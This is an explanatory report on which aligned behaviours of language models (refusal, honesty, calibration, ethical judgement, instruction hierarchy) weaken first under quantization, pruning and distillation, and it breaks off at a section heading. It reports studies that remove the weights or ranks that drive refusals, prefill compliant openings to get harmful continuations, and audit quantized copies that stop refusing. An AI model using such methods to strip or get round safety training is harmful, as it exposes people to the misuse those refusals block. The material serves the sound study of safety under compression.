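# Which parts of aligned behaviour language models lose first when their capacity shrinks

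## How models are made smaller and how loss of aligned behaviour is measured

A language model is a program that predicts text using billions of numbers called weights, or parameters. Developers train their models to be useful and to behave within limits: to decline requests for help with serious harm, tell the truth, admit uncertainty, distinguish acceptable conduct from unacceptable, and put a developer's instructions above a user's. People in the field call this aligned behaviour. Developers usually test for it on the model at full size and precision, but many users run a smaller or less precise copy. Researchers disagree about which of these behaviours weakens first in the copy. Some find that refusals weaken first, some find that fine ethical judgement does, and others find no consistent order across models. Most of their measurements come from open models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters,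 roughly the range that fits on a phone or laptop, and are much weaker evidence about the largest commercial systems.

A model's capacity is how much it can store and compute, which depends on the number of weights and the precision of each. Compression means making a trained model smaller or reducing the resources it needs to run. The original is the uncompressed model, which serves as the baseline for the compressed copy.

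### Why the tested model is often not the one that runs

Models are made smaller mainly to save memory. A weight in the usual 16-bit format takes two bytes, so a model with seven billion weights needs about 14 gigabytes, which is more than most flagship phones can give an app, according to *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026). At 4 bits per weight, the same model needs about 3.5 gigabytes. Flagship phones in 2026 run models of up to roughly 4 billion parameters in 4-bit form, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026).

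Some developers compress their own models. Apple's technical report *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes an on-device model compressed to 2 bits per weight and a server model compressed to 3.56. In June 2026 Apple announced a successor, also compressed and again with about 3 billion parameters on the device. The announcement includes human graders' judgments but doesn't specify the number of bits per weight or whether the graders judged output from the compressed models.

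People who run open models on their own machines mostly download them as GGUF files, the format used by the program llama.cpp. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that the party who made the file is usually not the party who released the model. They examined 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. None recorded enough about how its files were made for an outsider to reproduce them exactly. The files may not have been tested either. In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) ran all 305 eligible files from 15 model lines in the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, and found that seven were useless for the coding tasks they should have handled. All seven were low-bit versions of models with at most four billion parameters.

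### Four routes to a smaller model

Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, which means rounding it to one of a few allowed values. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, give the simplest version of the rule. For a group of weights w and N bits,

Q(w) = Δ · round(w / Δ), with Δ = max|w| / 2ᴺ⁻¹

The step Δ is the distance between neighbouring allowed values. With five weights, the largest of which is 0.80, and 4 bits per weight, the step is 0.80 / 8 = 0.1, and the computer stores each weight as a whole number from −8 to 7.

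| Weight | Divided by 0.1 | Stored number | Value the model now uses | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 7 (8 is out of range) | 0.7 | −0.10 |
| −0.33 | −3.3 | −3 | −0.3 | +0.03 |
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.02 |
| 0.08 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.1 | +0.02 |
| −0.04 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 | +0.04 |

Two weights that used to differ are now equal, and the smallest is now zero. At 2 bits the step would be 0.4, and the last three weights would all become zero. A single outlier has a similar effect. If the largest weight had been 8.0, the 4-bit step would have been 1.0 and the other four weights would have rounded to zero. Software therefore rounds weights in small groups, often of 128, each with its own step.

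The effect of a rounding error depends more on the input the network multiplies it by than on the error's size. Lin, Tang and colleagues rounded a model of 6.7 billion parameters to 3 bits, and its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better) rose from 10.86 to 23.54. Keeping the 1% of weight channels with the largest inputs at 16 bits lowered perplexity to 11.39, while keeping the 1% with the largest weights lowered it only to 22.37. Their method, AWQ, protects the important channels without storing them separately. It scales their weights up before rounding and scales the inputs down to match, which makes the rounding error proportionally smaller. GPTQ, the other common method (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022), rounds a layer column by column and after each step adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to keep the layer's output as close as possible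 to the original. GGUF files store weights in blocks, each with its own scale, and a label such as Q4_K_M refers to a mix of precisions. Apple's 2-bit model used quantization-aware training, which simulates rounding during training so that the weights adapt to it. Engineers also quantize a model's working memory of the conversation so far.

Pruning sets weights to zero or removes whole parts of the network. Simply deleting the smallest weights fails badly on large language models. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed Wanda in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*. It scores each weight by its size times the typical strength of its input, and deletes the weights with the lowest scores. A weight of 0.2 on an input of strength 10 scores 2 and a weight of 0.5 on an input of strength 1 scores 0.5, so Wanda deletes the second even though it is larger. SparseGPT,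 an earlier method, also adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the deleted ones.

Both methods can delete the lowest-scoring weights wherever they occur, which is unstructured pruning, or follow a 2:4 pattern, in which at least two of every four neighbouring weights must be zero. Recent NVIDIA chips can skip zeros arranged this way, and *Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks* (2021) measured a nearly twofold speedup on large matrices. But the 2:4 pattern can reduce accuracy more, because it forces the deletion of an important weight when three of the four matter. When Sun and colleagues used Wanda to remove half the weights of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 60.0% to 54.2% with unstructured pruning and to 48.5% with the 2:4 pattern.

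These methods differ in how much storage and time they save. *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) reports that 4-bit quantization cut the Llama 3.1 8B file from 14.96 to 5.40 gigabytes. The pruned copies stayed at 14.96 gigabytes because a zero takes as much space as any other number unless the file format compresses it. Of the pruned copies, only the 2:4 ones ran much faster.

Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. At each position in a text the teacher assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the student learns to match the whole list, where ordinary training would show it only the token that actually came next. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs*, use the standard loss,

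L = Σᵢ pᵢ · log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where pᵢ is the teacher's probability for token i and qᵢ the student's. The loss is zero when the lists agree. If the teacher gives three tokens 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it comes to about 0.085. Both lists are first softened: the program divides the raw scores by a number called the temperature before turning them into probabilities, and a temperature above 1 flattens the list, which makes the teacher's ranking of the unlikely tokens easier to learn from. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), the classic account, recommends adding a small term for the true answer as well. The student sees the teacher only on the texts in the training set, so a set without harmful requests contains no examples of the teacher refusing them.

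Distillation also takes far more computation than the other methods. In von Rad and colleagues' comparison, Wanda took 41 seconds on Llama 3.1 8B and GPTQ took ten minutes. They estimate 120 to 140 hours on about 256 processors for Minitron, a pair of 4-billion-parameter models that NVIDIA made by cutting parts out of Llama 3.1 8B and then distilling.

The last route is to train a small model from scratch. Such a model has no original to compare it with. There may be a larger model in the same family, but with a different training history, so a gap between the two may come from the data as easily as from the size. Comparing small models with compressed ones is still useful in practice, because capacity depends on both the number of weights and their precision. A model with 1.5 billion weights at 4 bits takes about 0.75 gigabytes, and one with half a billion weights at 16 bits takes about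 1 gigabyte.

### What the calibration set does

GPTQ, AWQ, Wanda and SparseGPT all identify which inputs are strong by running a small sample of text, called the calibration set, through the model. This is unrelated to calibration of confidence, which is discussed below. According to *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning* (Williams and Aletras, 2023), the set commonly holds 128 passages of 2,048 tokens, usually from the web. The choice of passages can affect accuracy more than developers had assumed. Williams and Aletras drew ten samples from the same collection of web text and used each to prune the same 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with SparseGPT. Accuracy on one small test of textual inference ranged from 52.7% to 61.7%. Results varied less with quantization than with pruning.

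GGUF conversion doesn't require a calibration set, but converting without one sometimes produces a broken file. Four of Patodiya's seven broken files were versions of one 3-billion-parameter coding model. The files she rebuilt had been uncalibrated rather than corrupt, and adding calibration at three of the four quantization levels raised the score from 0 to between 76 and 113 of 164 tasks.

Web text contains few refusals, so a compression method calibrated on it may treat weights that matter mainly for refusing as unimportant. Von Rad and colleagues showed the same kind of effect for mathematics, where a calibration set that included worked problems raised a pruned Llama 3.1 8B's score on grade-school arithmetic from 36.9% to 55%.

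### Five behaviours and their tests

Refusal is the simplest to test. Researchers send the model a list of harmful requests, such as AdvBench, and measure the share it declines, called the refusal rate. Careful studies also count over-refusals, in which the model declines a harmless request that resembles a harmful one ("how do I kill a Python process?"). Deciding what counts as a refusal is harder. Some studies search the answer for stock apologies, while others use a second language model to judge it. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) flags every case where the two methods differ by 20 points or more. Automated judges also make mistakes. The classifier that von Rad and colleagues used matched human labels on 91% of answers overall, but on only 61.5% of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a refusal.

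Compression can make a model answer in gibberish, which is neither safe nor unsafe and is rare in ordinary safety tests. If only unsafe answers are counted, this failure can look like an improvement in safety. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) counts such answers separately, as invalid. After quantization with SmoothQuant, a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model's share of unsafe answers fell from 6.9% to zero, but 99.8% of its answers were invalid.

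Honesty means not asserting what the model has reason to think false, and admitting what it does not know. Most studies test truthfulness, which is close to honesty, with questions that invite a popular but false answer, usually from TruthfulQA. Von Rad and colleagues' truthfulness score also covers invented facts and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user believes. A compressed model that has lost a fact scores lower on truthfulness without having become less honest, so a deception test has to separate lying from ignorance. Researchers first ask a question neutrally to find out what the model answers, then ask it again under a prompt that rewards a different answer, such as one giving the model a sales role, and count the contradictions.

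Calibration is agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in bin) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 75% are right, and 40 at 60% confidence, of which 55% are right. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. Confidence can be the probability the model assigns to its answer or a figure it states in words, and the two may differ. A low error doesn't guarantee that the model's confidence helps users decide which answers to trust. For example, a model that reports 50% confidence in every answer and is right half the time has an error of zero.

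In most tests of ethical judgement, a model reads a short scenario and gives a verdict. Lin, Zhu and colleagues use ETHICS and Social-Chem-101, in which the model judges whether conduct is acceptable, and MoralChoice, in which it chooses between two actions. Many of the items have an answer that nearly everyone accepts, because accuracy is meaningful only when there is an agreed answer. A high score therefore shows that a model knows common norms, but it is weaker evidence of how the model handles cases where considerations conflict, which is where fine judgement would be expected to fail.

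The instruction hierarchy is the rule that instructions from the developer or system outrank the user's, which outrank text from tools and documents. A test gives the model conflicting instructions from two ranks. For example, the system instruction might require every reply to be in French while the user insists on English. The score is the share of replies that follow the higher-ranked instruction. A good test also runs the system instruction alone, because a model that can't write French would fail the conflict test regardless of how it ranks instructions.

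Published scores often combine different behaviours. The "safety" score in *UNICOMP* averages resistance to jailbreaks, refusal of misuse, and avoidance of over-refusal. A compressed model that stopped refusing altogether would score lower on the first two and higher on the third.

### Choosing an answer and writing one

In many tests, a program computes the probability the model assigns to each of the given answers and counts the most probable one as the model's choice, so the model doesn't write anything. Knowledge and ethics tests often work this way. Refusal tests have to let the model write freely, and so do most tests of conflicting instructions.

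Multiple-choice and written tests can give very different pictures of the same pruned model. Von Rad and colleagues pruned half the weights of Llama 3.1 8B with Wanda, and the model kept 84% of its score on multiple-choice knowledge tests but only 40% on reasoning tests, most of which require written working. This may be because errors build up over the hundreds of steps in a written solution, whereas a multiple-choice answer takes a single comparison. On GPQA-Diamond, a hard science test in the reasoning group, the score fell from 33.3% to 23.3%, about what guessing among its four options would give (25%). Von Rad and colleagues attribute this relatively small drop to the multiple-choice format, but a score at chance level has little room to fall further.

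Models can also keep writing fluently after they lose knowledge. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) found that small models at low precision still write rare words that they can no longer define. Neither writing an answer nor choosing one is always the stricter test, so a finding that refusals fail before or after ethical judgement may partly reflect which format was used to test each.

### What "lost first" can mean

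Loss is commonly measured by retention, which is the compressed model's score divided by the original's, times 100. If the original refused 90% of harmful requests and the compressed model refuses 63%, retention is 70. Because retention compares average scores, it can stay at 100 while individual answers change in both directions. "Lost first" may then mean the behaviour with the lowest retention at a chosen level of compression.

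"Lost first" may also mean the behaviour that shows a loss at the mildest compression, after allowing for noise. The noise depends heavily on the size of the test. In *UNICOMP*, the knowledge test MMLU has 14,042 questions and a margin of error of under one point. The instruction-following test has only 300. When a 4-bit copy scored exactly the same as the original on it, the 95% interval for retention ran from 74.5% to 125.5%, so a real loss of 10% could go undetected.

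The behaviour lost "first" may also mean the one that declines most relative to general ability. This meaning is closest to the fear that a compressed copy will seem as capable as the original but no longer behave as it should. Kadadekar marks a copy as a hidden danger when its general quality stays within 2 points of the original's and its refusals fall by at least 10 points. Subtracting the loss in general ability can't change the order of the behaviours when there is only one general score and one level of compression, because the same number is subtracted from each. The order can change when each behaviour has its own control, a test of ability in the same format.

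A hypothetical model shows how much the three meanings can differ. The noise column gives the smallest change, in points, that a test of that size can reliably detect.

| | Test items | Noise | Original | 4 bits | 3 bits | Retention at 3 bits | Retention of the control at 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 100 | 8 | 90 | 88 | 63 | 70 | 95 |
| Ethical judgement | 5,000 | 2 | 80 | 76 | 64 | 80 | 90 |
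| Obeying system over user | 200 | 10 | 50 | 48 | 30 | 60 | 62 |

The control task for refusals is answering harmless questions, the one for ethical judgement is answering multiple-choice knowledge questions, and the one for the instruction hierarchy is following a system instruction that no other instruction contradicts.

Which behaviour is lost first depends on the measure. At 3 bits, the instruction hierarchy has the lowest retention, at 60, followed by refusals and then ethical judgement. Ethical judgement shows a loss at the mildest compression. Its 4-point drop at 4 bits exceeds the noise, while the drops in the other two behaviours do not until 3 bits. Refusals decline most relative to ability, falling 25 points below their control, compared with 10 for ethical judgement and 2 for the instruction hierarchy, where the model has mostly lost the skill of following system instructions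 at all. The finding that ethical judgement fails at the mildest compression is the most fragile of the three. If the ethics test had 100 items instead of 5,000, the noise would be about 11 points, and all three behaviours would appear to fail together at 3 bits.

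## The view that refusals are lost first

On this view, refusals are lost first in the sense that they decline most relative to general ability. Developers teach refusals late in training, using very little data compared with the text from which the model learned language, and the weights that produce refusals seem to make up a small part of the network. Compression methods are designed to preserve a model's predictions on ordinary text, where refusals are rare. Compression errors that hardly affect those predictions could therefore remove many of the refusals and leave a copy that seems as capable as the original.

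### The weights that matter for refusing

An early attempt to locate refusals in the network came from Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They looked for weights in two Llama 2 chat models, of 7 and 13 billion parameters, that matter for safety and for little else. They scored each weight on two sets of examples, one of harmful requests with the model's own refusals and one of harmless instructions with ordinary answers. Their main score was

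importance of w = average of |w · ∂L/∂w|

where L is the loss, which is lower the more probable the model finds the reply. The gradient ∂L/∂w is how fast the loss changes as the weight changes, so the product estimates what would happen to the loss if the weight became zero. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.02 scores 0.01.

Many weights scored high for both safety and usefulness. When Wei and colleagues deleted the top-scoring safety weights from the smaller model, it stopped refusing, but its average accuracy on six ability tests also fell, from 58% to about 35%. They then deleted only the top safety weights that did not also rank high for usefulness, less than 3% of all weights. The share of harmful requests that the model failed to refuse rose from zero to over 90%, while accuracy stayed above 50%.

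Wei and colleagues repeated the exercise with what they call ranks, the simpler matrices that add up to a weight matrix. Each rank captures one pattern in the layer's output. They removed the ranks that mattered for refusals and were at right angles to those that mattered for usefulness. Removing fewer than 100 of 4,096 ranks, about 2.5%, was enough to weaken refusals. In one example, the model failed to refuse 71% of harmful requests in ordinary use and still scored 58% on the ability tests.

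This shows that someone looking for the refusal weights can remove them with little other damage, at least in Llama 2 chat. Compression doesn't target those weights. When Wei and colleagues deleted weights at random as a control, removing 10% pushed accuracy below 50%, and safety declined noticeably too. Pruning with a calibration set of ordinary text lies somewhere between targeted and random removal, because weights used mainly for refusing would get low scores and be removed first. Rounding is further from targeted removal, since it changes nearly every weight a little.

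### The first few tokens of a reply

Refusal may also be fragile because it depends heavily on how a reply begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama 2 7B Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful instructions. When they began the base model's replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", its share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, even though the base model has had no safety training. For the Gemma 7B base model, the share fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. A base model can already continue a refusal once it has begun, so safety training can succeed by changing little more than the opening.

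Qi and colleagues compared the aligned and base models token by token on harmful answers, using the same kind of measure as the distillation loss. The models differed far more over the first few tokens than later on. When the researchers supplied the start of a harmful answer, the aligned models continued with harmful content more than half the time, compared with almost never when they generated the opening themselves.

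Ordinary training gives a model little reason to learn more than how to open with a refusal. People who write example replies don't start to answer a harmful request and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores the model's own replies, and once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful beginning for the developer to penalize.

If a refusal depends on a few early tokens, a small rounding error could change one of them and so change the whole reply. Qi and colleagues didn't test compression, so this is an inference from their results. Later work qualifies the idea that safety is shallow. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of harmful replies and read the model's internal state there. Harmful and harmless content became easier to tell apart as the reply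 got longer, so the model still represented the harm while it continued writing. How deep safety goes also depends on the training. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged form of preference training suppressed unsafe tokens between positions 20 and 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as the standard form did.

### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, give a more general reason to expect aligned behaviour to be fragile. They argue that a model disturbed after alignment training tends to return towards what it learned in pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses huge amounts of ordinary text. They call this tendency elasticity.

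Their argument treats a language model as a way to store data in fewer bits, which is a different sense of "compression" from making the model smaller. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a token to which the model gives probability p, so a token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit and one with probability 1/8 takes 3. The better the model predicts a dataset, the fewer bits per token the code needs, so bits per token measures how well the model fits that dataset.

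Ji and colleagues then picture each dataset as a tree of possible texts that branches at every token. A model of limited size can learn the tree only down to a certain depth. If it learns from several datasets together, it learns a single tree, in which each probability is an average weighted by the size of the datasets:

p = Σ |Dᵢ| · pᵢ / Σ |Dᵢ|

Suppose there are 999 pretraining texts for every alignment text, and a certain continuation has a probability of 0.1 in the pretraining data and 0.9 in the alignment data. The shared tree gives it a probability of 0.999 × 0.1 + 0.001 × 0.9, or about 0.101, which is close to the pretraining value because there is so much more pretraining data.

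The last step adds a disturbance in the form of a third dataset, D₃, much smaller than the alignment data D₂, which is in turn much smaller than the pretraining data D₁. Writing γ₁ and γ₂ for the model's fit to the pretraining and alignment data, the theorem states that

dγ₂/dl ≈ constant · k · dγ₁/dl, where k = |D₁| / |D₂| and l = |D₃| / |D₂|

With 1,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, the fit to the alignment data changes on the order of 1,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data. The shared tree is almost identical to the tree for the pretraining data alone, so a small addition hardly affects how well it fits that data. The shared tree fits the alignment data much more loosely, so the same addition changes that fit more. Ji and colleagues compare the two datasets to springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the softer spring further.

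The proof needs strong assumptions. The datasets must be independent, and the probabilities of texts within each must follow the same heavy-tailed (Pareto) distribution with the same parameters. Ji and colleagues call this choice of distribution the main theoretical limitation. The theorem also treats the model as learning all the data at once, so it can't show whether learning refusals late makes them fragile. According to the paper's formula for γ, a higher value means a better fit, but Ji and colleagues interpret it as a worse one. The theorem therefore supports the ratio between the two changes better than the claim that both are losses.

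The evidence that they are losses comes from experiments by Ji and colleagues. In the first, they fine-tuned three Llama models in stages and saved a copy after each stage. They then trained later copies on the outputs of earlier ones, and earlier copies on the outputs of later ones. Training later copies on earlier outputs gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons. The gap was sometimes tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721), and it may be partly because the earlier copies' text was easier to predict. In the second experiment, they trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe replies and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training started out safer but lost their safety faster.

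All of these disturbances were further training. Rounding introduces errors into the weights without adding new data, and Ji and colleagues neither tested it nor showed that the theorem covers it. They also found that the initial drop was steeper in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model than in ones of 4 and 0.5 billion, which counts against using elasticity to explain losses in small models. Even if the theorem extended to rounding, it would apply to anything a model learns from a small dataset, including honesty and the instruction hierarchy. It gives a reason to expect models to lose alignment before ability, but they would lose refusals first among aligned behaviours only if refusals had the least training data.

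### Kadadekar's audit

The most direct evidence from compressed models is Kadadekar's June 2026 audit. It covers six open models of about 1 to 7 billion parameters in 51 combinations of model and format. Of these, 40 are GGUF versions at up to seven levels of precision, including the six baselines. The other 11 are 4-bit copies, five made with AWQ and six with GPTQ. Kadadekar tested each combination for text quality, refusals, truthfulness, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks.

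Kadadekar found nine hidden-danger cases, in which refusals fell by at least 10 points while text quality fell by no more than 2. A tenth case narrowly missed the quality limit. The quality column below shows BERTScore, which measures how close a model's text is in meaning to a reference answer.

| Model | Format | Change in text quality (points) | Change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
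| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GGUF Q3_K_S | +0.98 | −13.64 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GGUF Q2_K | +2.39 | −12.27 |
| Mistral 7B (near miss) | GGUF Q2_K | −2.12 | −11.36 |

Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies are hidden-danger cases. Both copies of Qwen2.5 1.5B lost quality and safety together, so an ordinary quality check would have caught them. Quality was also a poor guide to safety across the whole audit. Kadadekar paired quality measures with safety measures in 36 ways, and in every pairing the two moved together in some models and in opposite directions in others.

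In the GGUF copies, no model's refusals changed by more than 3 points, as scored by the automated judge, at the popular 4-bit level, Q4_K_M, or at any level above it. AWQ and GPTQ also use about 4 bits per weight, so the number of bits can't explain their larger losses, but the software might. Kadadekar ran the GGUF files in llama.cpp through Ollama and the other copies in AutoAWQ and AutoGPTQ, and the baselines appear to belong to the GGUF series. Programs can differ in how they wrap a user's message before passing it to the model, which can affect refusals. Some of the loss attributed to AWQ and GPTQ may therefore come from the change of program.

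The rises in quality are a reason to take that possibility seriously. Rounding removes information, so it is odd that a 1-billion-parameter model gained more than 8 points from it, and odder that the copies with the largest gains lost the most refusals. Something besides rounding error may have changed how these copies answered. If the definition required that quality neither rise nor fall by more than 2 points, five of the nine cases would remain, with refusals down by 12 to 23 points, which is still a serious loss but much smaller than 68.

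The labels are less of a concern. Gemma 3 12B was the main judge, and Claude Sonnet 4 relabelled 11,470 answers as a check. The two agreed on 89.9% of them, and none of the ten cases changed category. But both judges are language models and could make the same mistakes. The measured size of the losses also depends on the method. The largest change in refusals among the GPTQ copies was 68 points on the direct measure and 51 using Gemma's labels.

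Kadadekar also looked inside the models for a sign that would identify the dangerous copies. The models' uncertainty about the first token of a reply did not shift more in those copies, as it might have if refusals fail because the opening of a reply becomes unstable. Changes in the models' confidence did not identify the dangerous copies either, and the refusal direction, a pattern of internal activity linked to refusing, hardly moved in any copy. The neurons that responded most differently to harmful and harmless prompts absorbed 1.39 times as much rounding error as the others. This fits the idea that refusal depends on vulnerable parts of the network, but the ratio was no higher in the dangerous copies than in the safe ones.

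The wording of the refusals was more informative. Copies that lost refusals also tended to lose their stock opening phrases and to begin their remaining refusals in more varied ways. Kadadekar combined four such changes into a score that flagged all ten cases and left 23 of the other 35 compressed copies in a low-risk group. Kadadekar built and tested the score on the same models, so it may not work as well on others.

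### Larger models and other kinds of rounding

Kadadekar's largest models have about 7 billion parameters, while Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested 11 models with 3.8 to 72 billion. They left the weights alone and rounded the numbers in the KV cache, which serves as the model's working memory of the conversation. Their explanation is that perplexity depends on the whole of a model's internal state, while refusal depends on a few dimensions of it. If those dimensions carry a much weaker signal than average, rounding noise will overwhelm them before it affects perplexity much.

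Mistral 7B behaved as this view predicts. With a 4-bit memory, it complied with 15.2% of the harmful requests it had previously refused, while its perplexity rose by only 3%. Other models didn't follow the pattern. Qwen2.5 7B lost 90.3% of its refusals at 4 bits, but it was already failing generally at 6 bits, where its score for following instructions fell from 69.5% to 16.8%. Llama 3.1 8B showed the reverse order, losing only 1.7% of its refusals at 3 bits even though its perplexity had climbed to 31. Size seemed to help, but large models could still fail. Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, was safe at 4 bits, but the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 lost 98.4% of its refusals at 2 bits.

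These percentages count changes from refusing to complying but leave out changes in the other direction, so the 15.2% for Mistral may overstate the fall in its refusal rate.

### Errors of the same size

If refusal is fragile in general, almost any large enough change to the weights should weaken it. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested this on two models of about 3 billion parameters. Kaya measured the error that 4-bit rounding adds to each weight, then made six artificial errors of the same size, three by shuffling the real error and three by drawing random numbers.

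Kaya gave Qwen2.5 3B the first eight tokens of a compliant reply and checked whether the model continued it. Real rounding made harmful continuations 6.2 points more common, while the artificial errors raised them by an average of 0.4 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. In Llama 3.2 3B, real rounding made the model comply with fewer jailbreaks, and the average effect of the artificial errors was again close to zero. Six draws is a small sample, and single draws moved Llama's compliance by as much as 7 points in either direction. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that any disturbance of this size weakens refusals, though particular rounding errors may do so.

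In Kaya's tests, an AWQ copy of Llama 3.2 3B complied with jailbreaks about as often as the original, whereas Kadadekar's AWQ copy of the same model refused 23 percentage points less often than the original. The prompts and software differed, so the results don't contradict each other, but AWQ evidently doesn't always cause a large loss of refusals in that model.

### Refusals beside other behaviours

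None of this shows that refusals are lost before other aligned behaviours. Kadadekar also measured truthfulness and bias, but defined the hidden-danger cases by refusals alone and didn't rank the behaviours. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) come closer to a direct comparison in *Jagged Robustness*. They tested Qwen3 4B before and after 4-bit rounding, mostly with 300 items per test. The table restates their results so that higher is always better.

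| Behaviour | Original (%) | 4-bit copy (%) | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining deceptive requests | 57.3 | 46.3 | 81 |
| Answering everyday requests | 66.0 | 57.7 | 87 |
| Ethical judgement | 68.2 | 62.9 | 92 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 85.3 | 81.0 | 95 |
| Following instructions | 83.3 | 82.3 | 99 |
| Truthfulness | 51.5 | 51.9 | 101 |

Refusals come fourth, and a 4-point drop on 300 prompts could be noise. A copy of the same model quantized with AWQ refused slightly more than the original. The tests also differ in format, since the model wrote its own answers on the refusal and deception tests but chose from given options on the ethics and truthfulness tests.

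The smaller Qwen3 1.7B appears to fit the view better, since at 4 bits it kept 52% of its refusals and 93% of its score for ethical judgement. But it had largely lost the ability to write coherently, which affects a refusal test much more than a multiple-choice one. It kept only 22% of its score for writing code, and 42% of its replies to harmful requests were highly repetitive, up from 3%.

The clearest counterexample is a larger model, Qwen3.6 27B, which *QuantiBias* (2026) compressed in steps from 16 bits per weight to just over 1. The model refused 98% of directly harmful requests at every step. Social bias in its writing was already rising between the 4-bit and 2-bit versions, while its general ability held steady.

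## The view that fine judgement is lost before plain refusal

Refusing an obviously harmful request takes little ability, because the model only has to recognise the topic and begin a familiar sentence. It takes more ability to weigh conflicting considerations, notice that a friendly request would deceive someone, or work out what a vague instruction means. On this view, compression reduces general ability first, and these behaviours weaken with it while the model can still produce stock refusals.

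Margins give a more precise reason to expect fine judgement to fail before refusal. A margin is how strongly a model prefers the option it picks over the next one. Suppose a model has a 98% probability of refusing to explain how to build a bomb and a 55% probability of calling a borderline act wrong. On the log-odds scale, where a probability p becomes ln(p / (1 − p)), the margins are about 4 and 0.2. If compression error lowers both margins by 0.5, the probability of refusal falls only to 97%, but the probability of calling the act wrong falls to 43%, so the model now calls it acceptable.

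Some evidence fits this view. According to *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026), Hua and colleagues tested 50 quantized models for social bias and found that uncertain answers were 3 to 11 times more likely to change than confident ones. Two other studies changed the prompt instead of the model. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that unstable verdicts cluster in borderline cases. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that emotional cues could reverse up to 20% of verdicts and that less capable models were easier to sway.

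A changed verdict can be as good as the original or better, though. If a model is right on 55% of its borderline verdicts, reversing all of them lowers its accuracy on those cases by only 10 points, whereas reversing refusals that are right 98% of the time lowers accuracy on them by 96. Borderline verdicts may therefore change first and still contribute little to the measured loss of accuracy.

### An early order of loss

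The idea that compression removes abilities in a fixed order predates most work on refusals. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) compared the ability to recall facts from training with the ability to use information in the prompt. They pruned four models of 13 to 33 billion parameters with SparseGPT and recorded how many weights they could remove before average accuracy fell by 5% of its original value.

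| What the model has to do | Weights removed before a 5% loss |
|---|---|
| Recall a fact with no help (two tests) | 30% and 40% |
| Find the answer in a supplied text (two tests) | 50% and 60% |
| Accept a supplied text that contradicts what it learned | 70% |
| Work out a rule from 32 examples (three kinds of rule) | 60%, 60% and 70% |

The test in the last row used made-up rules for sorting lists of numbers, so that knowledge of the world could not help. Models trained small from the start showed the same order. Going from 30 billion to 13 billion parameters lowered accuracy in recalling facts by more than 5%, but a model with 6.7 billion parameters was still good enough when the answer was in the prompt.

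Jin and colleagues suggest, but did not test, the explanation that each independent fact may need its own share of the weights, while one general procedure for learning from examples can serve any task. If that is right, judgement should suffer before refusal, because a stock refusal is a single response that covers thousands of requests, whereas knowing what people find acceptable means knowing a great many separate norms. But Jin and colleagues tested no aligned behaviour, and refusal also depends on knowing which things are dangerous.

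### Recognising a fact and recalling it

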